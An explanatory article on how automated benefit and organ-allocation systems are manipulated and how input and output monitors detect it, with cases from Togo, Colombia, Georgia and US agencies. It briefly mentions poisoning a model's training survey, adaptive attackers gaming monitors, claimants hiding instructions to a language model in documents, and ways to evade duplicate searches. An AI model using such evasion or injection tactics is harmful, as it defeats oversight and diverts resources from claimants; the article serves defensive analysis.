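# Detecting anomalies in the inputs and outputs of AI systems that distribute resources

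## How automated distribution systems work and how they are manipulated

Governments, hospitals and charities use software to help allocate scarce resources such as cash benefits, subsidised insurance, housing and donated organs. A *distribution system* is software that scores, ranks or matches *claimants* (the people, households or firms that could receive the resource) to decide, or help decide, who gets it. Some people try to manipulate these systems because the results can affect people's finances and sometimes how long they live. *Manipulation* means deliberately changing data, identities, rules or records to alter who gets what.

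One defence is anomaly detection. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, describes it as establishing normal behaviour and raising an alert when something strays too far from it. An *input monitor* checks the data entering a distribution system for anomalies, and an *output monitor* checks the scores or allocations the system produces.

Many of these systems contain no machine learning. *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources* (Das, 2022) describes a growing use of AI to help allocate housing, organs and donated food, but its examples of scores include a questionnaire rating the vulnerability of homeless people and a formula for the severity of liver disease. The OECD's *Modernising access to social protection* reports that welfare agencies mostly use AI for chatbots and back-office work, and that other kinds of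 automated decision-making remain more common. Much of the best evidence about manipulation therefore comes from fixed formulas and data matching. This evidence applies fairly well to trained models too, since a false address or a bribed clerk can defeat them in the same way.

### One claim, from phone call to payment

Togo's Novissi programme is a useful example because a machine-learning model helped choose its recipients. The government launched it in April 2020, when a COVID-19 lockdown stopped many people from working, and later that year extended it to the rural poor with the charity GiveDirectly. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022) helped design the rural system and describe it in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*.

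The farmer dials a short code on any mobile phone and enters basic information, including a voter ID number. The voter registry supplies the farmer's home canton, the smallest administrative unit in Togo. The country's two phone companies supply records of past calls, texts, data use and mobile-money transfers. These records show who contacted whom, when, for how long and through which cell tower.

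Data collection is the easiest step to interfere with, because claimants produce much of the data themselves. The simplest method is to give a false answer. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) cites a census that added a question about flat-screen televisions. To look poorer, people then under-reported owning one by 16% in a follow-up survey. Das mentions reports of similar lying in Los Angeles, where homeless people's own answers affect their score.

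An attacker can also invent the claimant. For *Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act* (2025), GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, applied for subsidised health insurance in the names of 20 fictitious people. The federal Marketplace, which uses eligibility rules and document checks rather than a learned score, was still covering 18 of them in September 2025, at a cost of more than $10,000 a month. GAO warns against generalising from such a small test. Intermediaries can also tamper with applications. GAO found at least 160,000 applications for 2024 that insurance agents or brokers had probably changed without permission. The people named on such applications can lose access to their medicines.

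The system then scores each person. Novissi's software turned each subscriber's phone history into hundreds of features, such as the number of contacts, the places calls came from and the size of money transfers. A model then estimated the subscriber's daily consumption from these features. Older programmes similarly use a proxy means test, which predicts consumption from things like housing quality, education and assets (*Poverty Targeting with Imperfect Information*, 2025).

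People can manipulate a score without falsifying any data. Björkegren and colleagues tested this in Kenya with 1,557 people and a smartphone app that paid them according to how they used their phones. One message offered up to 1,000 shillings if the app predicted that the user was a high earner. Participants could change their outgoing messages more easily than their incoming ones, and simple averages more easily than complicated patterns such as the variability of call length. When they knew how the scoring worked, the predictive performance of standard models fell by 23% on average. Every record in such a case is true, so checking it against the phone company's logs would not reveal the manipulation. Someone who similarly learns how a monitor works and changes their behaviour to avoid it is an *adaptive attacker*.

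People can also manipulate the model itself by adding erroneous data to its training set, a kind of attack that computer scientists have studied. Novissi's model was trained on a telephone survey of 8,915 subscribers, so false answers in the survey could have shifted the scores of people who never took part. One respondent among thousands would barely change the result, but an interviewer or a data supplier could alter many answers at once.

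Officials who handle the scores can manipulate them more directly. Björkegren and colleagues cite a study of Colombia, where local officials learned the eligibility rule for a social programme. The manipulation that followed amounted to 7% of the national health and social security budget.

The allocation rule turns scores into decisions. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026) writes the usual rule for cash transfers as

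π(x) = 1 if f(x) ≤ t, and 0 otherwise,

where x is what the programme knows about a household, f(x) is its estimated consumption and t is a cut-off that depends on how many households the programme can afford to pay. Novissi considered only people in the 100 poorest of Togo's 397 cantons, and had money for 29% of those who registered. With a fixed budget, a cheat who gets under the cut-off pushes an honest claimant out.

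Anyone who can edit the cut-off or the list of cantons could redirect thousands of payments without anyone submitting a false claim. For this reason, OWASP's *Input threats*, guidance from a non-profit group of software-security practitioners, recommends recording both the claims and any changes to models, parameters and safeguards. Where a language model reads the applications, claimants may also hide instructions to the model in their documents.

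If our farmer's score is low enough, Novissi sends about $10 every two weeks by mobile money. Other programmes put an employee between decision and payment, and that employee may be corrupt, as in two cases at Michigan's unemployment insurance agency, which used ordinary claims processing with staff review. IRS's *State contractor sentenced in $3 million unemployment fraud scheme* (2021) describes outsiders who filed false claims daily, many under stolen identities, and a contract worker who took bribes to release more than 700 of them. The scheme cost about $3.8 million. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former State Employee and Co-Conspirator Sentenced for Stealing Unemployment Insurance Benefits* describes a case in which the monitor worked, but the examiner responsible for responding to its alerts was stealing. The examiner closed fraud alerts, uploaded false documents, certified the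 claims as valid and paid a colleague to alter others.

The last step is the record, which auditors consult later and which often feeds the next decision. In January 2026 a grand jury indicted a Houston transplant surgeon on charges of making false entries in patients' medical records. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the entries made patients on the liver waiting list ineligible for organ offers. Organ matching of this kind uses fixed criteria. *Memorial Hermann physician accused of falsifying records to deny patients life-saving care* (KPRC, 2026) reported that the surgeon pleaded not guilty. In August, *Former Memorial Hermann transplant physician accused of falsifying patient records* (Parker, Saavedra and Martinez, 2026) reported that another federal court appearance was due that week. If the charges are true, the manipulation took a resource away from people, and a monitor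 looking only for suspicious recipients would have missed it.

### Strange data from honest people

On the day Togo's Novissi programme launched, the government counted 4.4 million attempts to register, in a country with roughly 8 million people and 3.6 million names on its voter registry. Legitimate applicants could produce a total like this, though it looks like an attack by automated software. Radio advertisements had been urging people to apply, and registering was difficult enough that the average registration in the later rural phase took four attempts. Many people also registered through somebody else's phone, which the programme allowed as long as each SIM had its own voter ID. Phone sharing is common in Togo, but a fraud analyst might see several SIM cards on one handset as one person with several identities.

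Honest mistakes can look similar to fraud in the data. GAO found that nearly 68,000 Social Security numbers were each used to get more than a year's worth of subsidised health cover in 2024. Some of these cases may be identity theft, and others may be typing errors. Officials told GAO that the Marketplace allows several enrolments per number so that the real owner can still enrol if someone else has used the number, whether by theft or by mistake.

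Populations also change. Aiken and colleagues found that when Novissi's model or its phone data were about 18 months old, the share of its chosen recipients who were truly poor dropped by 10–14%. This happened without any cheating, because the link between phone use and poverty had changed. An invented claimant would have no phone history, but 27% of rural registrations also matched none, probably because people had bought new SIM cards or rarely used their old ones.

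Rare but genuine need is the hardest of these to tell from manipulation. Someone who loses a job, a spouse and a home within a month will produce very unusual data, and is the kind of person many programmes exist to help. Aiken and colleagues suggest that future systems could detect people in crisis from changes in their phone use, but a monitor for tampering might flag the same changes.

Mistaken allocations are also weak evidence of manipulation. In the researchers' evaluation, Novissi's model missed 53% of the poorest people it was meant to reach, with no manipulation involved. Manipulation differs from these cases in being intentional, but the data do not record intent.

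### What an alarm is worth

An *alarm* is therefore a monitor's signal that a case or pattern departs from what was expected, not a finding of wrongdoing. The Togo researchers used a very simple monitor when they cleaned their phone data. They treated any number that averaged more than 100 calls or 100 texts a day as a spammer's and dropped its transactions. This removed 107 of the 5.83 million numbers in the 2020 data. The 100-a-day limit is a *threshold*, the level of suspicion at which a monitor raises an alarm. A threshold of 50 would have caught more spammers, but probably also more legitimate users, such as busy shopkeepers.

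Monitors fail in two ways. A *false alarm* is an alarm on a case that nobody manipulated, and a *missed attack* is manipulation that raises no alarm. Four rates describe how often each thing happens:

- The *base rate* is the share of all cases that are in fact manipulated.
- The *detection rate* is the share of manipulated cases that raise an alarm.
- The *false-alarm rate* is the share of unmanipulated cases that raise an alarm.
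- *Precision* is the share of alarms that are right.

Suppose a programme receives 1,000,000 claims, of which 0.5% are manipulated, and its monitor has a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 2%. Those sound like good figures. There are 5,000 manipulated claims, so the monitor catches 4,500 and misses 500. But there are also 995,000 honest claims, and 2% of them is 19,900. Investigators therefore face 24,400 alarms, of which 4,500 are right: a precision of about 18%. Writing b for the base rate, d for the detection rate and f for the false-alarm rate, the general formula, which is a form of Bayes' theorem, is

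precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f).

Here the probability of manipulation given an alarm is 0.0045 / (0.0045 + 0.0199), or 0.184. The alarm multiplies the odds of manipulation by d/f, which is 45, but the odds started at 1 to 199, so they rise only to 45 to 199, well below even.

The same monitor gives very different results when the base rate changes:

| Base rate | Manipulated claims | Right alarms | False alarms | Missed attacks | Precision |
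|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 50,000 | 45,000 | 19,000 | 5,000 | 70% |
| 0.5% | 5,000 | 4,500 | 19,900 | 500 | 18% |
| 0.05% | 500 | 450 | 19,990 | 50 | 2% |

Even catching every manipulated claim would raise precision only to 20% at a base rate of 0.5%. For half the alarms to be correct, the programme would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 2% to about 0.45%.

This argument is well known in computer security. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson imagined a small network that logs 1,000,000 records a day and suffers two break-ins, each leaving traces in ten records, for a base rate of 0.002%. Even if a detector caught every break-in, a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean that only about 2% of its alarms were correct. For two thirds to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to around 1 in 100,000, and the anomaly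 detectors whose published results Axelsson reviewed had much higher rates. Axelsson concluded that false alarms limit such detectors more than any inability to recognise attacks, and expected staff to start ignoring a detector that was usually wrong.

The problem has lasted. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, calculated that with a typical modern detector, one large network would need almost 37,000 analysts on every shift just to look at the false alarms. (That counts individual packets of data, which is about the worst case.)

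If manipulation of benefit programmes is nearly as common as in the example, an equally accurate detector would raise a smaller share of false alarms there than in Axelsson's case, because 0.5% is 250 times Axelsson's base rate. But false alarms in benefit programmes can do more harm. Erbacher's analysts clear an alarm in five minutes, while a household under investigation may go without money until somebody decides its case.

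Erbacher found that researchers use "false alarm rate" for several different quantities, so published figures need careful reading. In the example above, the phrase could mean the 2% of honest claims that raise an alarm, the 82% of alarms that are wrong, or even the 10% of manipulated claims that the monitor misses. Erbacher also objects to "accuracy", the share of all cases that a monitor classifies correctly. The monitor in the example is 98% accurate, but one that never raised an alarm would score higher, at 99.5%.

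All these calculations need a base rate, which can't be estimated from alarms alone because they leave out missed attacks. A *random audit* can estimate it by fully checking randomly chosen cases, whether or not they raised an alarm. Audits may also deter false claims. Das describes work showing how checking claimants' answers afterward can give them a reason to tell the truth.

People disagree about whether the 500 missed attacks or the 19,900 false alarms should worry a programme more. GAO, which faults the Marketplace's managers for not updating their fraud-risk assessment since 2018, favours close monitoring to catch more of the manipulation. Security practitioners such as those at OWASP, and economists such as Björkegren and colleagues, focus more on limiting what an undetected attack can take, through restricted access, caps and scoring rules that still work when people game them. Welfare-rights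 advocates would first protect the people a monitor wrongly flags, and the OECD raises similar concerns about discrimination and exclusion.

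## The case for monitoring: finding manipulated data at the input

The first argument for close monitoring is the size of the losses. GAO's *Payment Integrity* (2026) estimates that US federal agencies made about $186 billion in improper payments in fiscal year 2025, of which 82% were overpayments. The yearly estimates since 2003 total about $3 trillion, and they exclude some programmes that agencies consider risky, such as Temporary Assistance for Needy Families, which gives cash to poor families.

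Not all of this is fraud. An improper payment is one that an agency should not have made, or made in the wrong amount, so the total includes honest mistakes and payments with too little paperwork to check. In 2024, GAO separately estimated fraud at between $233 billion and $521 billion a year, based on data from 2018 to 2022. That range is disputed, partly because GAO had to simulate the fraud that nobody detected. Rowland reported for The Center Square, a news service, that the Biden administration called the estimate "not plausible", whereas the Trump administration also puts the losses at hundreds of billions. GAO's *Tax Fraud*, published in September 2026, estimates that tax fraud costs $116 billion to $304 billion a year, but that includes evaded taxes as well as falsely claimed refunds.

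Officials can also point to monitors that stop money going out. According to the IRS, its screening of tax returns prevented $88 billion in invalid refunds from 2018 through 2024. Journal of Accountancy's *IRS stops billions in identity theft refunds but needs data earlier* describes one part of this work, a set of filters that selected about 7.5 million returns in 2024 and 2025 and stopped $7 billion in fraudulent refunds. (How many of the 7.5 million were honest is a separate matter.)

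The second argument is that anomaly detection can expose schemes that nobody thought to write a rule against. In *Fraud and Improper Payments*, GAO's chief scientist, Thomas (2026), told Congress that machine-learning models might reveal anomalous patterns faster and at a larger scale than was possible before. But the successes in that testimony came from simpler checks that someone had to think of in advance. Fixed rules found $4.7 billion in pandemic business loans that went to ineligible recipients or unauthorised uses. Matching insurance subsidies against death records found over 58,000 dead recipients, about 7,000 of whom had reportedly died before they enrolled. Colombia's poverty index is a better test of the claim. Newspapers had already reported allegations that politicians were trading interviews for votes, but researchers worked out the scale of the manipulation from odd patterns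 in the data.

### The jump at 47

From 1994 to 2003, Colombian municipalities interviewed households for a Census of the Poor. A fixed formula, not a trained model, turned each family's answers into a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. Camacho and Conover list the formula's weights in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*. For example, a dirt floor added nothing and a cement floor added 3.6967 points. Urban families who scored 47 or less could get subsidised health insurance. The central government supplied the questionnaire and the scoring software, but each municipality ran its own interviews and processed the answers.

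Sometime after July 1997, the government gave local officials the formula. Camacho and Conover (2010) examined the records of about 18 million urban residents and found that from 1998 many more families scored just below 47 than just above it. The gap grew until 2003. Before 1998, it was too noisy to distinguish from zero.

The jump suggested that somebody was lowering scores, but not how. Camacho and Conover therefore recalculated every score from the recorded answers. If officials had lowered only the final score, it would differ from the recalculated one. In most cases the two matched, and the recalculated scores also jumped at 47, so most of the manipulation must have been in the answers.

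This check also turned up a large anomaly that may have had an innocent cause. For about 11% of people, the demographic part of the score did not match. Most of the discrepancies came from income, which the formula measures in multiples of the minimum wage. At some point the software had prompted data-entry staff to type in that year's minimum wage, and a wrong entry, accidental or deliberate, would have changed the score of everyone that staff member processed. Differences of this kind appeared in 720 of the 785 municipalities with records. A monitor that flagged every mismatch would have flagged about 2 million people.

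Impossible values exposed the crudest tampering. Nearly all the weights have four decimal places, so the formula almost never produces a whole number. Four municipalities in one region had whole-number scores that the formula could not have produced, all below 47. Some families had a score of exactly zero, which would require the worst possible answer to every question. Most of these families, 14,354 of them, were in eight municipalities.

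The search for copied answers found far more. For each municipality and month, Camacho and Conover calculated the share of families whose four component scores (education, housing, demographics and utilities) exactly matched those of another family. They flagged the places and months where this share was in the top fifth, and identified about 415,000 people with suspiciously similar answers. A relative threshold like this flags people even in a dataset without manipulation, so the total proves little by itself. But 91% of the flagged people were interviewed after 1997, and 97% scored below 47, compared with about half of the respondents in a 1993 national household survey.

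One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people in a single day. They lived in different neighbourhoods, yet all of them scored 31 and had identical schooling, earnings and possessions. Their records also listed the same supervisor, coordinator and data-entry person. Households lying independently are unlikely to have produced this pattern. The jump at 47 would not have revealed it, because 31 is far below the cutoff.

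Camacho and Conover tested several innocent explanations:

- **A quirk of the formula.** Some scores can arise from more combinations of answers than others. They worked through about 16 billion possible combinations and found no jump at 47.
- **The recession of 1999.** More families may really have become poor. But national household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, whose respondents had no benefit to gain, showed no jump. By 2003 the survey scores had moved up as the economy grew, while the census scores had moved down.
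- **Better targeting.** Municipalities may have got better at finding poor neighbourhoods, or poorer municipalities may have done their interviews later. The mix of places changed little over time, and in any case better targeting would shift the whole distribution instead of cutting it off at exactly 47.

They also found a plausible motive. In the six months before mayoral elections, the jump was larger where the previous election had been close, and they did not find this relationship in the comparison periods they tried. This pattern makes political manipulation likely but doesn't show who ordered it.

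Not every anomaly linked to elections was fraud. Before officials had the formula, the number of interviews rose sharply around elections, apparently because voters thought an interview was enough to qualify. Camacho and Conover call this strategic but not necessarily corrupt. A monitor that tracked only the number of interviews would have flagged this increase, but raised no alarm after 1998, when the serious manipulation began.

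Roughly three million people had their scores changed, by a rough calculation, so the search for copies found at most about a seventh of them. The rest appear only as an excess of families on one side of a line on the graph, which doesn't show which families they were.

### Testing for a jump at a cutoff

The economist Justin McCrary published a formal version of this check in *Manipulation of the Running Variable in the Regression Discontinuity Design* (2008). It rests on the idea that, without manipulation, there should be about as many families just above a cutoff as just below it. The test has four steps:

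1. Sort the scores into narrow bins, none of which straddles the cutoff.
2. Fit a line to the bin counts on each side separately, giving more weight to bins near the cutoff.
3. Extend both lines to the cutoff, to get an estimated density f₋ from below and f₊ from above.
4. Compute θ = ln f₊ − ln f₋ and divide it by its standard error, which measures how much θ would vary by chance.

Suppose the three one-point bins below 47 contain 1,100, 1,200 and 1,300 families, in rising order of score, and the three above contain 1,000, 980 and 960. Straight lines fitted to each side, without the extra weighting, reach 1,350 and 1,010 at the cutoff, so θ = ln(1,010 / 1,350) = −0.29. The standard error is about 0.05, which makes the gap nearly six standard errors wide, and chance would almost never produce it. The test works much less well on small populations. In a town with a hundredth as many families,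 the same proportional gap would be only 0.6 standard errors wide, and the test would miss it.

Testing for a jump in the number of scores at the cutoff also requires a cutoff that people know and can aim for. If the programme ranks everyone first and sets the cutoff later according to its budget, cheats have no number to aim for, so their false scores spread out. A jump can also occur without cheating, when interviewers round numbers or when people respond legally to the rule, for instance by working fewer hours to stay eligible.

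The legal response is a difficulty in Georgia, where households rather than officials seem to have manipulated the data. *Welfare Eligibility Manipulation* (McConnell and Millán-Quijano, 2024) studies a national cash programme there that also uses a fixed formula. Payments fall in steps as a household's score rises, with the largest drop at a score of 65,000. A household that thinks its score is wrong can request another interview after a year.

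The distribution of scores from the first interview was smooth at 65,000. Scores from the last interview bunched just below that threshold, and a newer version of the density test gave a p-value that rounded to zero. There was no bunching at 57,000 or 60,000, where less money was at stake. The records also included the reason for each new interview, which let the researchers trace the source of the bunching. About 10% of households just below 65,000 had asked for a new interview, compared with about 30% just above. The share of households whose new interview the agency had triggered, for example after a birth or a change in income, did not jump at 65,000.

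Some of the extra requests for new interviews were probably honest, however, because a household that an interviewer wrongly scored at 65,100 has much more to gain from a correction than one wrongly scored at 63,000. McConnell and Millán-Quijano treat the requests as a proxy for manipulation, but the changes in households' answers between interviews are better evidence. Households that requested a new interview became less likely to report owning livestock, relative to households that the agency reassessed. Reported land and housing quality, which are harder to hide, did not change in this way. Even so, some households may have sold their livestock because they needed the money.

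The households that responded to the cutoff were more often rural, and somewhat poorer than others with similar scores. McConnell and Millán-Quijano estimate that the manipulation added at least 25% to the programme's initial spending on the households they studied. If they are right about the livestock, the monitor found a real and expensive problem, but many of the people responsible were poor by any standard.

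### Looking for copies

A duplicate search starts with a choice of fields to compare, such as answers, addresses or bank accounts. The software then groups the records by place and date, counts the matches in each group, and compares the count with what chance would produce. If any two honest records match with probability p, a group of n records should contain about

p × n(n − 1) / 2

matching pairs. With p at 1 in 100,000, a town of 1,000 families would have about five accidental pairs. A city of 10,000 families would have about 500, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of records. A monitor that raised an alarm at, say, 50 matches would therefore flag every honest city.

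People who live in similar conditions also have similar records. Families in a new housing estate may have the same walls, floor, water supply and number of rooms, and refugees in a camp may share an address and an arrival date. Interviewers who copy old answers to finish early also create duplicates, without meaning to change who gets a benefit. The Colombian copies were so suspicious because they combined different neighbourhoods, the same staff and scores that qualified for benefits.

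Someone who knows about the method can easily evade it. Changing one answer per record defeats an exact search. A looser search that counts near matches will catch this, but it raises p and produces more accidental pairs. People who coordinate without copying each other may leave no duplicates, and finding them requires information about the links between them.

### Comparing one period with another

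Manipulation that is too subtle to spot in any one record may still shift the whole set. A two-sample test compares recent data with a reference period. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a common one, uses the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

D = max |F₁(x) − F₂(x)|,

where F₁(x) and F₂(x) are the shares of records at or below x in each period. Suppose 50% of last year's 10,000 claims scored 47 or less, and 53% of this year's 10,000 do. D is then at least 0.03. With samples of this size, chance alone would push D above 0.019 only about 5% of the time, so the test raises an alarm. To compare many variables at once, analysts can train a classifier to tell old records from new ones. If it beats guessing on records it was not trained on, the two periods differ.

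A test like this responds to any change, whatever the cause. A recession, a reworded question, a new region joining the programme or the ageing phone data in Togo could all set it off. Repeated testing makes this worse, because a programme that tests 20 stable variables every month at the 5% level should expect about one false alarm a month.

Small amounts of manipulation will usually go undetected. At the 0.5% base rate used earlier, manipulated claims can move D by at most 0.005, about a quarter of the gap needed in the example. The reference period can also contain manipulated data. Colombia's 2003 census scores might have looked fairly normal compared with those from 2002, because municipalities were manipulating scores in both years. The household surveys were a much better reference because no benefits depended on them.

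### Scoring one record at a time

The checks described so far do little to catch a single false claim. To catch one, a monitor has to measure how far one record differs from the others.

The simplest approach is distance from the mean, adjusted for correlation. Statisticians call this the Mahalanobis distance, and its square is

d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ),

where x is the record, μ is the average record and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much each variable varies and how the variables move together. Suppose income and spending have a correlation of 0.8. One household is two standard deviations above average on both, and has a d² of 4.4, which is unremarkable. Another is two above average on spending and two below on income. Each figure is as unusual as before when taken alone, but the combination gives a d² of 40.

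The distance is the same whether the second household is hiding income or living on savings after losing a job. A more careful cheat would also understate spending, which would reduce the distance. Large-scale manipulation can also shift μ and Σ, so that false records begin to look average. Robust versions of the method reduce this problem by estimating μ and Σ from the most central records, but they fail once false records make up most of the data.

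Reconstruction error is the difference between a record and the version rebuilt after compressing it. In the same example, the software could compress the two figures into their average and use that as its guess for both. The first household's 2 and 2 average to 2, so the error is zero. The second household's 2 and −2 average to 0, so the squared error is 2² + 2² = 8. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses and rebuilds records with many variables and more complicated relationships. It learns to rebuild whatever is common in its training data. *ICLAD* (2026) points out that most deep detectors assume those data are virtually clean. An autoencoder trained on the municipality with 45,000 copied records would probably rebuild the copies very well. It might be worse at rebuilding the records of honest families from a region missing from its training data, or of the first people to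 use a new answer option.

An isolation forest takes a different approach. Fei Tony Liu, Kai Ming Ting and Zhi-Hua Zhou introduced it in 2008, on the principle that a few random cuts are enough to separate an unusual record from the rest. The software takes a random sample of records, picks a variable at random, and splits the sample at a random value of that variable. It keeps splitting until each record is alone or the tree reaches a depth limit, and repeats the process for many trees. The score is

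s(x) = 2^(−E[h(x)] / c(n)),

where E[h(x)] is the average number of splits needed to isolate record x, and c(n) is the average expected for a random tree built on n records:

c(n) = 2H(n − 1) − 2(n − 1)/n, with H(i) ≈ ln(i) + 0.577.

For a sample of 256, c(n) is about 10.2. A record that takes 10.2 splits has a score of 0.5, and one that takes four has a score of about 0.76. Records with scores closer to 1 are more suspicious.

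An isolation forest may give high scores to genuine but unusual records, such as a family of eleven in one room or a widow with a large house and no income, because they take few splits to isolate. It misses false records that resemble ordinary ones. *Calibrating Tabular Anomaly Detection via Optimal Transport* (2026) notes that the method's core principle breaks down when anomalies don't take far fewer splits to isolate than normal data. Copies are an extreme case, since no split can separate identical records. In the Colombian municipality, an isolation forest would probably have scored the 45,000 copies as normal and the few families with real answers as suspicious.

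### Which detectors work best now

*MacrOData* (Ding, Klüttermann and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of the recent comparisons, testing 14 detectors on 2,446 datasets. Of those datasets, 790 contain real-world anomalies such as fraud, faults and attacks. The results below combine all the datasets and rank the detectors by a measure that rewards high precision across many thresholds.

| Detector | How it works | Average rank (1 is best) | Head-to-head comparisons won |
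|---|---|---:|---:|
| OutFormer | Pretrained on other tables | 4.8 | 69% |
| EGMM | Combines many bell-shaped clusters | 4.9 | 68% |
| TabPFN-OD | Pretrained; predicts each variable from the others | 5.2 | 66% |
| LOF | Compares how crowded a record's surroundings are with its neighbours' | 6.2 | 58% |
| DTE-C | Neural network trained on each dataset | 6.8 | 52% |
| Isolation forest | Random splits | 9.6 | 34% |

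The leading pretrained models, called tabular foundation models, need no training or tuning on the new data. Neural networks trained separately on each dataset did worse than many older methods, mostly because the networks' results depended heavily on their settings.

The isolation forest's low rank is surprising because the method is so widely used. *How Far Can Untrained Neural Networks Go in Anomaly Detection* (2026) still lists it among the competitive baselines, citing ADBench, an older benchmark of 57 datasets. Ding and colleagues argue that ADBench mostly contains crude outliers that stand out on many variables at once. Manipulated claims are unlikely to stand out in this way, so the newer ranking is probably the better guide for a benefits programme.

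Even the newer benchmark tests detectors under favourable conditions. The detectors trained only on normal records, which a programme with years of undetected manipulation cannot supply. Ding and colleagues also dropped any dataset where a classifier given the correct labels could not distinguish the anomalies from normal records reasonably well. This makes sense for a benchmark, but it removes the cases where a false record looks just like a true one.

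The data can matter more than the detector. *Revisiting Energy-based Tabular Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen anomaly a higher score than a randomly chosen normal record, so guessing would get 0.5. On a set of network attacks, an autoencoder scored 0.99 and an isolation forest 0.96. On bank-marketing records, they scored only 0.73 and 0.62. Benefit claims may be closer to the bank records, since a false claim only has to resemble a true one, while a denial-of-service attack floods a network with unusual traffic.

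Most of these methods produce scores but do not separate normal records from anomalies, which *TACTIC for Navigating the Unknown* (2026) describes as a problem in practice. Even when the scores rank records well, someone still has to decide where to set the threshold for treating a record as suspicious.

Confirmed cases from past investigations greatly improve detection. In *Rethinking Weak Supervision in Anomaly Detection*, Yao, Hou and colleagues (2026) compared 36 methods while varying how many known anomalies the software could learn from. With labels for 1% of the anomalies, a specialised detector called DevNet did best on tables, scoring 0.555 on a precision-based measure where 1 is perfect. CatBoost, a general-purpose classifier, scored 0.521. With labels for 10%, CatBoost rose to 0.715 and DevNet to only 0.666. A programme that has investigated many cases may therefore do better with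 an ordinary classifier than with a specialised anomaly detector. But its labels come from schemes that investigators have already found. A classifier trained only on Colombia's zero scores, which the recorded answers could not have produced, would probably have missed the 45,000 people who all scored 31, because the sign of manipulation there was copying.

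## The case for monitoring: comparing allocations with what the rules predict

An input monitor can pass every record and still miss a scheme. Suppose a broker files 4% of a programme's applications, but the broker's clients receive 7% of the awards. If each application lists an ordinary income, address and family size, the pattern appears only in the results. Other schemes don't involve changing the inputs. The Michigan examiner who closed fraud alerts did so after the software had processed the claims, so perfect checks on the applications would not have stopped the payments.

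Output monitors compare allocations with a prediction of what they should have been. The best-documented case is the American system for donated organs, in which a fixed formula, not a trained model, ranks the patients. People then decide whether to follow the ranking, and in recent years they have often not done so.

### Replaying the rule

The most direct check is to run the official rule again and list every allocation that differs from the result. The monitor needs the data the system used, the version of the rule in force at the time, and a record of who received what. If a recipient does not appear in the rerun's results, a reviewer checks whether there was a permitted reason.

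A replay catches changes people make after the scoring, such as an edited score or a favour from a clerk, but it misses false inputs because they produce the same result the second time. This is why most of Colombia's poverty scores matched when Camacho and Conover recalculated them. If the Houston surgeon did falsify patients' records, a replay would have excluded the same patients again.

Organ allocation suits this method because the matching system saves its ranking of patients. When a donor becomes available, one of 55 non-profit procurement organisations enters the donor's details into the national system, which ranks the compatible patients. According to GAO's *Organ Transplantation* (2026), the hospital treating the highest-ranked patient has an hour to accept or refuse the organ, and the next hospital has 30 minutes. An analyst can replay an allocation by checking whether every patient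 ranked above the recipient on the saved list received an offer.

Staff who skip a patient are supposed to enter a code giving the reason. In *Expedited Transplant Allocation Using a Paired Kidney Cohort*, Yu, Husain and colleagues (2026) looked for the first such code in each kidney's list. If a donor's two kidneys go to the patients ranked 30th and 150th, and the first code appears at number 100, the first kidney counts as placed in order and the second as placed out of order.

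By this definition, the number of kidneys transplanted out of order rose from 328 in 2020 to 4,595 in 2024, or 22.6% of that year's kidney transplants from deceased donors. Procurement organisations also began skipping patients much nearer the top of the list. The first patient skipped was typically 466th in 2020 and 29th by 2024. A New York Times investigation reprinted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser (2025) described a kidney that went to a man 3,557 places below a patient whom officials had passed over.

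Other researchers found the same trend with different numbers. *Out-of-sequence placement of deceased donor kidneys is exacerbating inequities* reports that out-of-sequence placements rose from 340 kidneys (2.3%) in 2020 to 2,931 (15.8%) in 2023. Yu and colleagues' categories add up to 3,489 for 2023. Guan, Studnia and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Predictions for Assessing Hard-to-Place Deceased Donor Kidneys*, used a narrower definition. He, Thomas and Reed (2026), in *Impact of the 2024 Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network Kidney Donor Profile*, used a broader one and found a later decline.

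| Study | What counts as a skip | Period | Kidneys placed out of order | Share |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Guan and colleagues | Three specific codes | 2022–2023 | 4,385 | 11.8% |
| Yu and colleagues | The same codes, plus "other" if the note contains a phrase such as "expedited" or "open offer" | 2024 | 4,595 | 22.6% |
| He and colleagues | The same codes, plus every "other" and a code that the software enters itself | Nov 2023–Oct 2024 | 4,589 | 20.2% |
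| He and colleagues | As above | Nov 2024–Oct 2025 | 3,807 | 16.8% |

The rows are not a single time series. The counts of 4,595 and 4,589 are almost identical, but the percentages differ by more than two points because the studies divide by different totals. He and colleagues divide by 22,762 kidneys, although elsewhere they count only 20,854 transplants in the same year. Using the smaller totals for both years would give 22.0% and 18.4%, so the fall is about three and a half points with either set of totals.

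### Tracking shares by region or intermediary

A replay can find more departures from the rules than anyone can investigate. The Times found that officials skipped patients for 19% of transplants in 2024, which is roughly 7,800 cases, or 150 a week. The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees organ allocation, has accepted that nobody can review them all individually. In *HRSA Feedback on the OPTN's Proposed AOOS Remediation Plan*, Lynch (2025) insisted that there should be no acceptable threshold for breaking the rules, but repeated an instruction to look for patterns by organisation and to prioritise these over routine reviews of single cases.

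The simplest pattern is a participant with too large a share. If an intermediary should receive a share p of n awards and actually receives x, the excess in standard deviations is

z = (x − np) / √(np(1 − p)).

For the broker at the start of this section, with 1,000 awards, np is 40 and x is 70, so z is 4.8, and chance is a poor explanation. The broker may still be honest, since a broker in a poor district should have more successful clients. To allow for this, p should come from data that the broker can't influence, like the household surveys used to check Colombia's scores.

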